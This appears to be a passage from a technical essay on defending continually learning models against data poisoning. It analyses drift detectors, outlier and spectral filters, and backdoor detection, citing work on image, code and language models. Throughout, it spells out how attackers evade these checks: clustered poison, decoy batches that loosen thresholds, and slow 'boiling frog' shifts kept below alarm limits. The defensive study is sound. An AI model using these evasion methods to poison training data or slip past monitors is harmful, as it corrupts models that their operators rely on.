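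The operator can also train a copy of the model on the batch and test it on a trusted set. A drop in accuracy suggests poisoning, but only if the trusted set is recent. When a new strain of influenza changes the usual symptoms, a model that learns about it correctly may do worse on last year's patients, even if doctors verified all of their diagnoses. A few hundred recent cases with verified diagnoses would be a better test, because learning from a real change should improve accuracy on them. Even this test usually misses backdoors, because no example in the trusted set contains the trigger.

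### A detector designed to resist injected drift

Korycki and Krawczyk tried to make the detector itself resistant to poisoning. They consider two kinds of attack. In an instance-based attack, the attacker corrupts individual examples, which can make the model adapt more slowly to a real change or overfit. In a concept-based attack, the false examples form a coherent distribution, which can imitate a new state of the world or make an old one seem to persist.

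The detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with a layer of inputs connected to a layer of hidden units. It adds a third layer for the class label. The network learns which combinations of features and labels are common in the stream.

1. Reconstruct each example. The network calculates its hidden units from the features x and the label y, then uses them to produce a reconstructed version of both. The error is R = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)²), where the tilde marks reconstructed values and yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.
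2. Average the error over a small group of 25 to 100 examples, and fit a line to recent averages to find their trend.
3. Test whether the trend in one group helps to predict the trend in the next. If it doesn't, signal a drift.
4. Update the network on the new examples.

Two additions to the last step protect against poisoning. The first multiplies the new data's contribution to each weight update by a factor that limits the influence of extreme examples. The second gives every input a gate and a separate model of noise. When a value appears to be corrupted, the gate closes so that the value does not affect the update.

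The method assumes that a real change will become more and more common in the stream, while attacks will come and go and make up only a small part of the data. It does not identify an attacker, and an attacker who adds a little more poison each day breaks that assumption.

Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on six artificial and six real streams of one to ten million examples. Each detector's alarms controlled when a decision tree adapted to new data. The instance-based attacks changed 5% to 25% of the labels at random. The concept-based attacks inserted 10 to 100 artificial concepts of 250 examples each, at most about 2.5% of any stream.

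With 5% or 10% of labels changed, all the detectors gave acceptable accuracy. At higher rates, the decision tree's accuracy was often close to guessing with the five existing detectors, but with the new one it did not fall sharply even at 25%. The inserted false concepts did more damage, and enough of them made accuracy worse than guessing with every existing detector. Without its two protective additions, the limit on extreme examples and the gates, the new detector was only slightly better than the existing ones. The limit helped more against changed labels, and the gates helped more against false concepts.

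To measure robustness, they define the relative loss

RLR = (M₀ − Mₗ) / M₀,

where M₀ is accuracy on the clean stream and Mₗ is accuracy at attack level l. If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the loss is 0.2. A lower value should therefore be better, but their results treat higher values as better. The new detector scores 0.82 on average under instance-based attacks and 0.75 under concept-based ones, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for the best existing detector. The formula for combining attack levels also divides by the number of levels twice, so with five levels no score could exceed 0.2. The scores can't be the quantity that the paper defines. They agree with the text in ranking the new detector first on all twelve streams, but they don't show how much accuracy it preserved.

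The experiments also don't show how well the detector separates attacks from real changes, because they measure the accuracy of the decision tree rather than how often the detector misclassified one as the other. The attacks were not designed to defeat this detector, and randomly changed labels are closer to ordinary noise than to a planned attack.

### Matching the response to the type of shift

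LargeMonitor, the image system that Yuan and colleagues built around a large pretrained model, tries to diagnose the cause of an alarm. It selects the new images that differ most from recent ones and gives them to a second model that interprets both images and text, usually Qwen3.6-Flash. This model attributes the alarm to new classes, a new style or setting, or corrupted data, or classifies it as false.

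The learner's response depends on the diagnosis. For new classes, it can add a module and leave its existing weights unchanged. For a new setting, it can adjust its features or replay more examples from that setting. For corrupted images, it can skip them, clean them up, or learn from them more slowly. It ignores false alarms.

The tested version uses milder adjustments. It trains hardest on new classes, half as hard on new settings and less still on corrupted images. It also keeps half of the corrupted images out of its store of old examples. On the benchmark that mixes all three types, these adjustments raised average accuracy over the stream from 80.5% to 82.1%. Final accuracy hardly changed, from 82.1% to 82.2%.

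Yuan and colleagues say that matching the response to the diagnosis did better than one fixed response, but their results include no fixed-response system. In their other experiments, the learner changed how hard it trained after each alarm, without any diagnosis. With the same number of stored examples, this raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 3.8 points on three image collections. Knowing when the data changed may therefore explain the whole gain on the mixed benchmark.

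The accuracy of the diagnoses is also unclear. Yuan and colleagues list diagnosis accuracy among their measures but report only one example. They call the tested version an "oracle", a term that normally means a system was given the correct answers.

None of the experiments included poisoning. A wrong diagnosis could be harmful in an attack. The learner trains most intensively on new classes, so it would do the same with poisoned images that an attacker had made to look like a new class.

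### Accepting an update only after a measured gain

The operator can train a candidate model and keep it only if it works better than the current one, instead of diagnosing the shift. SHIFT-JEV, which Saeed and colleagues designed for language models that choose among fixed options, does this whenever labelled data arrives from a new source or task. It trains the candidate on part of the data and compares it with the current model on 80 other examples.

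This comparison counts only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the candidate wins 12 of them and loses 5, a result at least that good would occur by chance about 7% of the time, which is below the 10% limit, so the candidate passes. If it wins 10 and loses 5, the figure is 15% and the candidate fails. A candidate must also lose no more than five percentage points of accuracy on older tasks. SHIFT-JEV applies the test to both a half-trained and a fully trained candidate and keeps the current model if neither passes.

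Saeed and colleagues tested this on a sequence of banking questions, new data with no shift, financial tweets, and requests that often matched none of the offered options. They ran each experiment three times. With a model of 0.6 billion weights, the system accepted all three useful updates in every run and always rejected the update on unshifted data. Final accuracy averaged 70.5%, compared with 69.3% when the system accepted every update, but the test helped in only two of the three runs. Most of the system's advantage over other methods came from how it trained.

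An earlier version adapted only when it detected a shift or a drop in accuracy. It never learned from the last task because the model was not doing worse there, although it could have done much better. This lowered overall accuracy by 4.6 points.

With a model of 4 billion weights, the system wrongly rejected the tweets in all three runs. The candidates gained 2.5 to 7.5 points, but the test's 80 examples were too few to rule out chance. The model ended with 65.9% accuracy on tweets, while methods that always trained reached 69% to 73%. A test with about 350 examples would have an 80% chance of confirming a five-point gain if the two models differ on a fifth of the examples.

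Saeed and colleagues did not test poisoning. The 80 examples in their test come from the new data, so if an attacker has changed that data's labels consistently, a candidate model that learns the false labels will pass. Microsoft's daily check of its recommendation model has the same weakness. Testing on recent trusted examples would correct this weakness, except for backdoors and targeted errors that those examples don't cover.

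### Alarms that an attacker provokes

An attacker can also benefit from triggering an alarm. In the running example, the monitor accepts a batch mean within 0.095 of the reference. A single record with a value of 200 pushes the mean past that limit and can block the whole batch. If the monitor clips values at 3, about 50 records are enough for a 95% chance of an alarm.

If the operator skips every flagged batch, such an attacker can stop the model from learning without knowing anything about how it works. At the measured rate of decline, the advertising model would lose its whole advantage in about 16 days.

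If every flagged batch goes to reviewers, an attacker can target the reviewers' time instead. Korycki and Krawczyk note that false drift uses up the budget for expert labels even when the experts recognise it as false. In the system that Yang and colleagues study, analysts can examine only the most unusual new files, usually 500 of them. One of the datasets has about 6,200 new files in a month. Someone who uploaded 400 harmless but very strange files could take up most of the analysts' time.

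Sethi and Kantardzic warn that reviewers may also stop trusting the monitor. In network security, *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) reports that a typical company's intrusion detector produces at least 10,000 alerts a day, more than half of them false. Analysts often ignore alerts or disable the rules that cause them. Meta's engineers also silenced their alerts about missing values, in a case that involved no attack.

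An attacker can also use harmless decoys to loosen the threshold. Suppose the monitor uses the seven-day rule, and reviewers clear a strange but harmless batch with a mean of 0.2. Once that batch joins the reference, the standard deviation of the seven daily means rises from about 0.03 to 0.08. For the next week, the monitor accepts means up to about 0.27, almost three times the previous limit, and the attacker can send poisoned data during that time.

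An alarm can even help poisoned data get into the training set. In Yang and colleagues' system, the most unusual files also become training data for the next classifier, because they show how software is changing. An attacker can therefore get files selected by making them unusual. In the simulated attack, the harmless programs that carry the trigger are candidates for this selection, and the most unusual of them enter the training set.

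Clipping extreme values makes alarms harder to provoke, and limiting how many items one source can add to the review queue protects the reviewers. If the operator can trace the strange records to a few accounts, it is often best to exclude those accounts and train on the rest of the batch, so that the attacker can't stop the model from learning.

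## Filtering poisoned examples out of a batch

An operator who cannot trace the suspicious records to a few accounts has to judge each record by its content. A filter does this automatically. It scores every example in the batch by how unusual it is and removes those above a cut-off before training.

### Simple rules

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) defines two filters that need only the mean of each class. The distance filter scores an example with features x and label y by its distance from the mean of its class, ‖x − μ_y‖. The slab filter counts only distance along the line between the two class means, |(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ(x − μ_y)|.

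Suppose legitimate payments centre on the point (0, 0) and fraudulent ones on (4, 0). A batch contains two unusual payments, both labelled legitimate, at (3, 0) and (0, 3). Each lies 3 from the centre of its class, so the distance filter gives them the same score. The payment at (3, 0) is more dangerous because it resembles fraud, and training on it would lead the model to accept similar payments. The slab filter gives this payment a score of 12 and the other 0. But it would also give 0 to a payment at (0, 1,000), which could badly distort the model, so the slab filter works best together with the distance filter.

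A loss filter trains a model on the whole batch and removes the examples the model fits worst. It would probably remove the payment at (3, 0) too, unless the batch contained enough similar payments for the model to learn them.

Another approach compares an example with its neighbours. Koh and colleagues tested a version that removes examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. It ignores labels, so it would keep the payment at (3, 0), which has many fraudulent payments around it. Deep k-NN, which *SAGE* (2026) describes, would catch this payment because it flags an example whose label differs from the most common label among its neighbours. Both versions need the examples themselves, while the distance and slab filters can work from stored means.

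If the operator has a trusted set, a filter can estimate how training on each example would change the model's error on that set. Retraining once per example would take too long, but gradients give an approximation. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i and g is the gradient of the average loss on the trusted set, a small training step of size η on example i changes the trusted-set loss by about −η g · gᵢ. When g · gᵢ is negative, training on the example makes the model worse on trusted data. The effect of a single example is tiny, and correct examples of an unfamiliar kind can also have a negative product. Like other tests on a trusted set, the filter usually misses backdoors, and it depends on the set being clean. *SAGE* cites a study in which five defences that rely on a trusted set failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned.

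### Outliers in many dimensions

Distance from the centre becomes a poor guide to whether an example is poisoned when examples have many features. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that if d features are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a typical example lies about √d from the centre. For embeddings with 768 components, that distance is about 27.7.

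Suppose an attacker replaces 5% of such a batch with examples whose value is 1 in every component. These also lie 27.7 from the centre, so the distance filter can't separate them from ordinary examples. Because they all lie in the same direction, together they move the mean by 5% of 27.7, or 1.39. Using the median of each component instead of the mean increases the shift to 1.83, because each of the 768 medians moves by 0.066.

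### The spectral filter

Poisoned examples scattered in random directions largely cancel out, so they barely move the mean. A filter that protects the mean therefore only has to find groups of examples that push it in the same direction. If such a group moves the mean far enough, it must also increase the variance in that direction.

Suppose an attacker controls a fraction ν of the batch, and the poisoned examples move the mean by δ in some direction. They must then lie an average of δ/ν from the true mean in that direction. Their mean squared distance is at least (δ/ν)², so they contribute at least ν(δ/ν)² = δ²/ν to the variance around the true mean, whichever direction the attacker chooses. If clean data has a variance of 1, the clean examples they replace would have contributed only about ν, so the total variance rises when δ is clearly larger than ν.

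Here is the calculation in two dimensions. A batch has 1,000 examples, of which 950 are clean, with mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in every direction. The other 50 all lie at (1.8, 2.4), a distance of 3 from the centre. About 11 of the clean examples lie at least as far out, so the distance alone is not conclusive. The poison moves the mean to (0.09, 0.12), a shift of δ = 0.15. The covariance matrix of the batch is

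Σ = 0.95 I + 0.0475 a aᵀ, where a = (1.8, 2.4),

and I is the identity matrix. The variance is 1.10 for the first feature and 1.22 for the second. In the direction of the poison, (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.95 + 0.0475 × 9 = 1.38, while at right angles to that direction it is 0.95. With 1,000 examples, chance typically changes a variance of 1 by about 0.045, so 1.38 is a clear sign that something is wrong.

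*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) turns this into an algorithm. The version below assumes the operator has first rescaled the data so that clean examples have a variance of about 1 in every direction.

1. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the remaining examples.
2. Find the direction v in which the variance is greatest, which is the leading eigenvector of Σ. If this variance is not much above 1, stop.
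3. Score each example by its squared distance from the mean in that direction, (v · (x − μ))².
4. Remove the examples with the most extreme scores and return to step 1.

In the example, each poisoned point scores 8.1. Removing every point that scores 8.1 or more eliminates all 50 poisoned points and about five clean ones. The largest variance then falls to about 1, so the filter stops. Apart from sampling error, the mean is back within 0.01 of its true value.

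The cut-off in step 4 depends on what the operator knows about clean data. If the clean data roughly follows a normal distribution, the filter looks for a distance beyond which there are many more examples than a normal distribution would produce. If the operator knows only a limit on the variance, the filter can draw the cut-off at random between 0 and the highest score, which makes an example's chance of removal proportional to its score. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with suitable scores for the most extreme examples, this removes at least as many poisoned examples as clean ones on average. In practice the cut-off needs tuning. A direct implementation of the original theory removed no outliers in many realistic tests, so Diakonikolas and colleagues adjusted the cut-off until the filter removed roughly the share of examples they believed to be corrupted.

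### The error guarantee and its assumptions

The theorems by Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that the examples start as independent draws from one distribution, and that an attacker then inspects them all and replaces a share ν with anything. With a probability of at least 90%, the filter estimates the true mean with the following error, where O(·) hides a constant factor.

| Assumption about the clean data | Examples needed, up to constants | Error of the estimated mean |
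|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 in every direction, and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution | d/ν², times logarithmic factors | O(ν √log(1/ν)) |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | (d/ν) log d | O(σ √ν) |

Neither error grows with the number of features d. For ν = 5% and σ = 1, the expressions are 0.09 and 0.22, ignoring constant factors, compared with the shift of 1.39 in the unfiltered embeddings.

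The error can't fall to zero, even with unlimited data. If two normal distributions have means about ν apart, an attacker can corrupt samples from either so that they look the same. In the two-dimensional example, if the 50 poisoned points lie only 1 from the centre, they move the mean by 0.05, but the variance in their direction is 0.9975, slightly less than in clean data, so the filter removes nothing.

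The guarantee also needs large batches. With 768 components and ν = 5%, d/ν² is about 307,000. In a clean batch of 1,000 examples, chance alone makes the variance in the most extreme direction about (1 + √0.768)² = 3.5, although the true variance is 1. The crude attack on the embeddings would still stand out because it raises the variance to about 37, but a subtler attack could keep it below 3.5.

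Experiments support the theory for large samples. With 10% corruption and 100 to 400 features, Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the filter's estimate was almost as accurate as the mean of the clean examples. The errors of simple pruning and several other methods grew with the number of features.

### Spectral signatures of backdoors

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied the same idea to images. They added 250 mislabelled pictures with a small trigger to the 5,000 training pictures in one class of CIFAR-10. A network trained on this data put about 90% of test pictures with the trigger into the attacker's class, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed normal.

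The cleaning method starts by training a network on the poisoned set and taking its embeddings of all the pictures in each class. It then finds the direction of greatest variance in the embeddings, removes the pictures that score highest along it, and trains a new network from scratch. In the experiments, it removed 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned pictures. This often removed all the poison, and the backdoor's success rate fell to within one percentage point of that in a network trained on clean data. The method failed on raw pixels because the trigger is too small a part of the picture, but it works on embeddings because a network that learns the backdoor amplifies the trigger. In a continual learning system, the operator would therefore have to train a disposable copy of the model on the suspect batch first.

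Their theory requires the squared distance between the clean and poisoned means to be at least 6σ²/ν. With 5% poison the means must be 11 standard deviations apart, and with 1% they must be 24 apart, so sparse poison is harder to separate. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on poisoned images that lay close to clean ones. Each poisoned class contained 100 such images, and the filter was allowed to remove 135, but for most pairs of classes it removed none of the poisoned ones. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-tested the filter on models of program code and found that the best number of directions to examine depends on the poisoning rate. More than ten worked well for low rates and three or fewer for high rates, but an operator doesn't usually know the rate.

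### Attacks designed to pass a filter

Koh and colleagues built attacks against a defender who uses any one of five filters: distance, slab, loss, nearest neighbours, or a filter that removes examples outside the main directions of variation. The attacker added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender then filtered out 5% of each class and trained a linear classifier on the rest. For each dataset, the last column shows the test error under the filter that worked best against the strongest attack tried.

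| Dataset | Features | Clean training examples | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 784 | 13,007 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |
| Dogfish, photos of dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| Enron, spam and legitimate email | 5,116 | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB, positive and negative film reviews | 89,527 | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |

The attacks place poisoned examples close together, so that they are one another's nearest neighbours and none looks isolated. A model that trains on the cluster is also likely to fit it, which keeps the loss on those examples low. Clustering works less well against the distance and slab filters, because a small cluster barely moves the class centres. To get past them, the attacker searches for the most harmful examples that the filters still accept. Such examples can do little harm when the classes are far apart and there are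 many examples per feature, as with the two digits.

This attacker has unusual advantages, such as knowing the clean training data, the training method and the test set. When the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker expected, the loss filter reduced the damage considerably, but the attacks remained effective against the other filters. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, so testing with those attacks alone would have made the filters seem more effective than they were.

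One response is to apply the spectral filter to gradients, since these determine what the model learns. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) trains a model, computes the gradient of the loss for each example, removes examples whose gradients are extreme in the direction of greatest variance, and repeats these steps until the filter removes nothing more. On the Enron data with 1% corruption, the error was 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for simpler filters and 3% on clean data. The method has a guarantee that does not depend on the number of features, provided the gradients of clean examples have limited variance for every setting of the weights. It finds weights close to the best ones when the loss is convex, but for a neural network it is only guaranteed to find a point where small changes to the weights bring little improvement.

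### Three regimes in online learning

All these experiments use a fixed training dataset. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies a linear classifier that updates its weights after every example. The attacker picks target weights and tries to move the classifier toward them by inserting examples that pass the filter.

In the easy regime, a simple attack quickly brings the model as close to the target as the attacker wants, and the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. In the hard regime, the attacker can't reach the target with any number of poisoned examples. In the intermediate regime, an attack may be fast, slow or impossible.

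The regime depends on which updates the filter allows. If labels are +1 and −1, each example moves the weights in the direction of yx, its features x multiplied by its label y. With one feature and class centres at 2 and −2, yx is about 2 for clean examples of both classes. The model learns a positive weight, and the attacker wants a negative one.

If the filter accepts only examples within 1.5 of their class centre, yx is always between 0.5 and 3.5. Every accepted example, poisoned or not, then pushes the weight up, so the attack is impossible. If the filter accepts examples within 3 of the centre, yx can be as low as −1, and the attacker can push the weight down. In the intermediate regime, the filter accepts some examples that push the weight towards the target but rejects the very small ones that the simple attack needs to approach the target precisely.

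A filter that limits only the overall size of x is always in the easy regime, because it accepts small examples in every direction. The slab filter did best: on four datasets, it could stay in the hard regime while keeping 70% to 80% of clean examples. Koh and colleagues had found that it reduced the damage by only a few percentage points, but their attacker was trying to raise the model's error, while Wang and colleagues' attacker was trying to reverse its weights completely. A filter that prevents the reversal may still allow a smaller, harmful change. Wang and colleagues also fitted their filters to clean data that the attacker could not alter.

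In a more realistic version, the attacker supplies 10% of the stream at fixed positions and tries to cause errors throughout. The attacker's success then depends on how quickly clean examples repair the damage. In one theoretical case, a single feature determines the label, and an attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In another, each clean example contains only one of 10,000 features. The same attacker almost certainly causes errors on at least half of the first million clean examples, because a poisoned example can alter many weights, while a clean one repairs only one.

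Experiments on real data were consistent with this. Attacks did the least damage on a small medical dataset with nine features and the most on film reviews. The error was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of clean examples. Stricter filters removed so much clean data that the model learned too slowly.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent filters look for more specific signs of poisoning. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares its filter with three others on 19 poisoned datasets that combine several kinds of data. Its filter caught 98.4% of the poisoned examples on average and at least 90% on every dataset, while the others averaged 47%, 37% and 7%. It also removed 5.4% of the clean examples. At those rates, filtering a batch of 1,000 examples, ten of them poisoned, would remove nearly all ten and about 53 clean ones. The comparison doesn't show how well the filter would work against attackers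 who adapt to it, as they did when they defeated the filters in Koh and colleagues' study.

Filtering works much less well when poisoned examples resemble ordinary ones. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested malware classifiers that take their training labels from antivirus programs. They manipulated those labels to make the classifiers misjudge 92% of the chosen files, using poison that made up only 0.06% of the training data for each target. The strongest of six defences reduced this only to 82%. Accuracy on other files hardly changed.

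*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors and a language model judge on language model training examples. The poisoned examples were ordinary-looking questions and answers with no harmful content. Most configurations found none of them, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that the filter finds.

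Defences may fail even when the defender knows the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tests defences on language models under two conditions, one of which gives the defender full knowledge of the attack's method and target, and concludes that poisoning can survive defences of this kind. It also includes a control that removes 10% of the examples at random, which any filter that discards a lot of data should at least outperform.

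### New but legitimate examples

A filter fitted to past data can prevent the model from learning about real changes in the stream. Suppose a slab filter accepts the middle 90% of a class, which covers 1.645 standard deviations either side of its old centre. If the whole class then moves by two standard deviations along the line between the centres, the filter discards 64% of its examples. The remaining examples are those most like the old data, and their mean is only 0.96 standard deviations from the old centre. The model therefore learns less than half of the change, however many batches arrive.

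Fitting the filter to the new batch instead would solve this when the whole class moves, but not when a small new group appears. In the two-dimensional example, the 50 points at (1.8, 2.4) could just as well have been customers using a new payment method, and the spectral filter would still have removed them. Diakonikolas and colleagues saw this happen when they added artificial noise to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. The filter removed most of the noise, but also some real people from Eastern Europe and Turkey, which had only four people in the data.

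The operator can reduce the harm of removing legitimate examples by storing removed examples instead of deleting them. If similar examples keep arriving from many independent sources, or experts confirm the labels on a sample of the stored examples, the operator can return the stored examples to the training data and refit the filter. Refitting it automatically would be quicker, but would also let an attacker change which examples the filter accepts.

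### Poison that raises no alarm

Many monitors examine individual examples only after an alarm, which saves computation and clean data. The filter therefore never checks poisoned examples that raise no alarm. In the running example, the limit of three standard errors allowed about 16 poisoned examples with a value of 2 in each batch. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of adding 480 of them over 30 days without raising an alarm.

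Filtering every batch only partly closes this gap. At the rate reported for TraceGuard, it would discard about 5% of the clean data every day. A spectral filter would also have little signal to detect, because the 16 examples raise the variance of the feature from 1 to only 1.047, about one standard error above normal. Pooling the 30 batches makes the same increase nearly six standard errors, which the filter could detect, but by then the model has already trained on the poisoned examples.

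## Gradual poisoning that stays below the threshold

The attacker in the last example added the same small amount of poison every day. Adding slightly more each day does greater damage, because each batch still resembles the ones just before it while the data moves steadily away from where it started. This is called a "boiling frog attack," after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats slowly enough.

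### A shift of 0.005 per batch

Suppose poison raises the mean in the running example by 0.005 per batch, and the monitor compares each batch of 1,000 with the average of the previous seven. The expected gap is then four batches' worth of increase, or 0.02. Its standard error is √(1/1,000 + 1/7,000), or 0.034, so the gap is only 0.59 standard errors.

An alarm limit of three standard errors flags about 0.8% of gradually poisoned batches, compared with 0.27% of clean ones. Over 200 poisoned batches, the mean moves by one standard deviation, and the operator sees 1.6 alarms on average instead of 0.5.

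Slower poisoning takes longer but causes fewer alarms in total, as the table shows.

| Rise in the mean per batch | Batches flagged | Batches needed to move the mean by 1 | Extra alarms on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 26% | 50 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 3.5% | 100 | 3.2 |
| 0.005 | 0.8% | 200 | 1.1 |
| 0.0025 | 0.4% | 400 | 0.5 |

A fixed reference would expose the attack much sooner. With a shift of 0.005 per batch, the expected mean reaches the limit of 0.095 at batch 19, and chance variation will usually trigger the alarm a few batches earlier. A CUSUM with the same reference would need only about ten batches. A growing reference that starts with 200 clean batches moves so little that the gap between it and the batch mean reaches the limit at about batch 20.

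But all of these would also flag a harmless change of the same speed, such as payments that grow with inflation. If an operator switches to a sliding reference to stop those alarms, an attacker can move the data just as fast without raising an alarm.

### When the attacker supplies all the new data

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses how far such an attack can go against a simple detector that learns from the data it accepts. The detector stores a centre c, accepts any example within a fixed radius r of it, and updates the centre after each accepted example. Security systems have used detectors of this kind to recognise unusual network traffic. A filter that refits itself to each accepted batch works in much the same way.

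The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious example that currently lies outside the radius. They assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current centre, and can add examples but not alter anyone else's. Let a be the direction from the original centre c₀ to the malicious example, as a vector of length 1. The displacement after i poisoned examples is

Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r,

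so a displacement of 1 means that the centre has moved by one radius towards the target.

The detector rejects any example further than r from the current centre, so the most effective poisoned example lies exactly r away in the direction of the target. Its effect depends on how much old data the detector retains.

Suppose the detector starts with n examples and keeps everything it accepts. The first poisoned example is one of n + 1, so it moves the mean by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. Adding these steps gives

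Dᵢ = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) examples to reach a displacement D. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had already shown in 2006 that the effort grows exponentially with the distance, even when the attacker has only a limited number of updates. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) treats the problem as a game between an attacker and a learner.

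Now suppose the detector gives the past a constant weight of n examples. Each poisoned example then moves the centre by r/n, however many have come before, and

Dᵢ = i/n.

This update has the same form as that of the toy model in the first section, which moves a fifth of the way towards each new batch and so behaves as if n were five batches. The table compares the two kinds of memory for n = 1,000.

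| Displacement, in radii | Poisoned examples needed if the detector keeps everything | Poisoned examples needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,400 | 5,000 |

Keeping all the data gives strong protection against distant targets but almost none against near ones. It also makes the detector slow to adapt to genuine change. Kloft and Laskov's *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010) calls unlimited memory unrealistic for that reason.

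They also tested different rules for which old example to discard. Discarding one at random gives the same average displacement, i/n. Discarding the one most similar to the new example seems safer, because it keeps more of the original variety. The attacker then has to place each poisoned example nearer to the old example it will replace than to any other, which limits how far one replacement can move the centre.

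This restriction matters little when the data has many features. By a rough geometric argument, the distance available to the attacker is about n^(−1/d) of the radius, where n is the number of stored examples and d is the number of dimensions. For n = 100, that is 10% of the radius in two dimensions and 95% in 100 dimensions. In simulations with 2 to 100 features, the centre moved steadily towards the target, and moved faster when there were more features.

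### When honest data pulls the centre back

These calculations assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If honest examples also arrive, they pull the centre back towards its original position, and they pull harder the further it has moved.

Let ν again be the attacker's share. A poisoned example moves the centre forward by 1/n, measured in radii. Honest examples average zero displacement, so each one pulls the centre back by D/n on average. The expected change per example is

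(ν − (1 − ν)D) / n.

The two effects balance at D = ν/(1 − ν). Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected displacement after i examples, honest and poisoned together, is

E(Dᵢ) = (1 − cᵢ) ν/(1 − ν), where cᵢ = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i.

The number cᵢ (not the centre) starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0. The expected displacement therefore approaches ν/(1 − ν), the number of poisoned examples per honest one, but never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. If an attacker sends one example for every ten honest ones, the centre moves by at most a tenth of a radius on average.

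In the running example, suppose the detector accepts values within three standard deviations of its centre. Moving the centre by one standard deviation displaces it by 1/3 of that radius, which requires ν/(1 − ν) = 1/3, so the attacker must supply a quarter of the data. When the centre has reached 1, the attacker's examples lie at 4 and the honest ones average 0, so the mean of the mixture is 0.25 × 4 = 1.

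| Attacker's share | Greatest average displacement, in radii | Greatest shift in the running example, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.031 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.333 | 1.00 |

The slow attack at the start of this section therefore needs more and more poison. To keep the mean rising by 0.005 per batch, the attacker needs about 3% of the data by batch 20, 14% by batch 100 and 25% by batch 200. In total, the attacker poisons about 27,000 of the 200,000 examples. The sliding monitor limits how fast the attacker can shift the mean, but the total shift is limited by the attacker's share of the data. An attacker who never controls more than 3% of the data can't push the mean past even the fixed reference's limit of 0.095, except by chance.

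The limit applies to the average displacement, and a single attack may exceed it. In a simulation with a 5% share, a window of 100,000 examples and 500,000 updates, the displacement stayed close to the predicted curve. It can vary more when the window is small. With 1,000 examples and a 5% share, the theorem gives a standard deviation of up to about 0.024, nearly half the limit of 0.053. An attacker who can keep trying succeeds if the centre comes close enough even once.

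The theorem also assumes that each new example has the same probability of being poisoned. If the detector's window covers only an hour or two, an attacker who controls 5% of a day's traffic could send all of it in a quiet hour at night, and the limit would then depend on the attacker's much higher share of that hour's traffic.

### Stopping when false positives rise

The limit of ν/(1 − ν) also depends on the detector accepting every honest example. As the centre moves, some honest examples fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back. If it rejects enough of them, the attacker can move the centre quickly.

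A rise in false positives, which are honest examples that the detector rejects, is a warning sign. In the running example, the detector initially rejects 0.27% of honest values. When its centre has moved to 1, it accepts values from −2 to 4 and rejects 2.3% of honest ones. An operator who halts learning when the false positive rate exceeds 1% would do so when the centre reached about 0.67.

Kloft and Laskov analyse a detector with this protection. If the false positive rate exceeds α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning. The expected displacement then satisfies

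E(D) ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

When α = 0, this equals the earlier limit. For a 5% attacker, the limit rises from 0.053 to 0.058 at α = 0.5% and to 0.080 at α = 2.5%. Strictly limiting false positives therefore preserves most of the guarantee without unrealistically assuming that the detector accepts all honest data.

This protection requires the operator to measure the false positive rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data for a period, such as 24 hours, until there is enough for a reliable estimate. But a rejected example could be honest or malicious, so the operator also needs examples known to be honest. If these come from an old trusted set, the measured rate will not reflect a genuine change in the data. If they are recent, a genuine change can raise the rate and stop the learning that was meant to adapt to it.

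### Experiments on web traffic

To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov used 2,950 ordinary requests to the web server of a German research institute and 69 malicious requests of 20 types, generated with Metasploit, a tool for testing network security. They adjusted the malicious requests to resemble ordinary ones in everything except the harmful content, and represented each request by the three-character sequences it contained.

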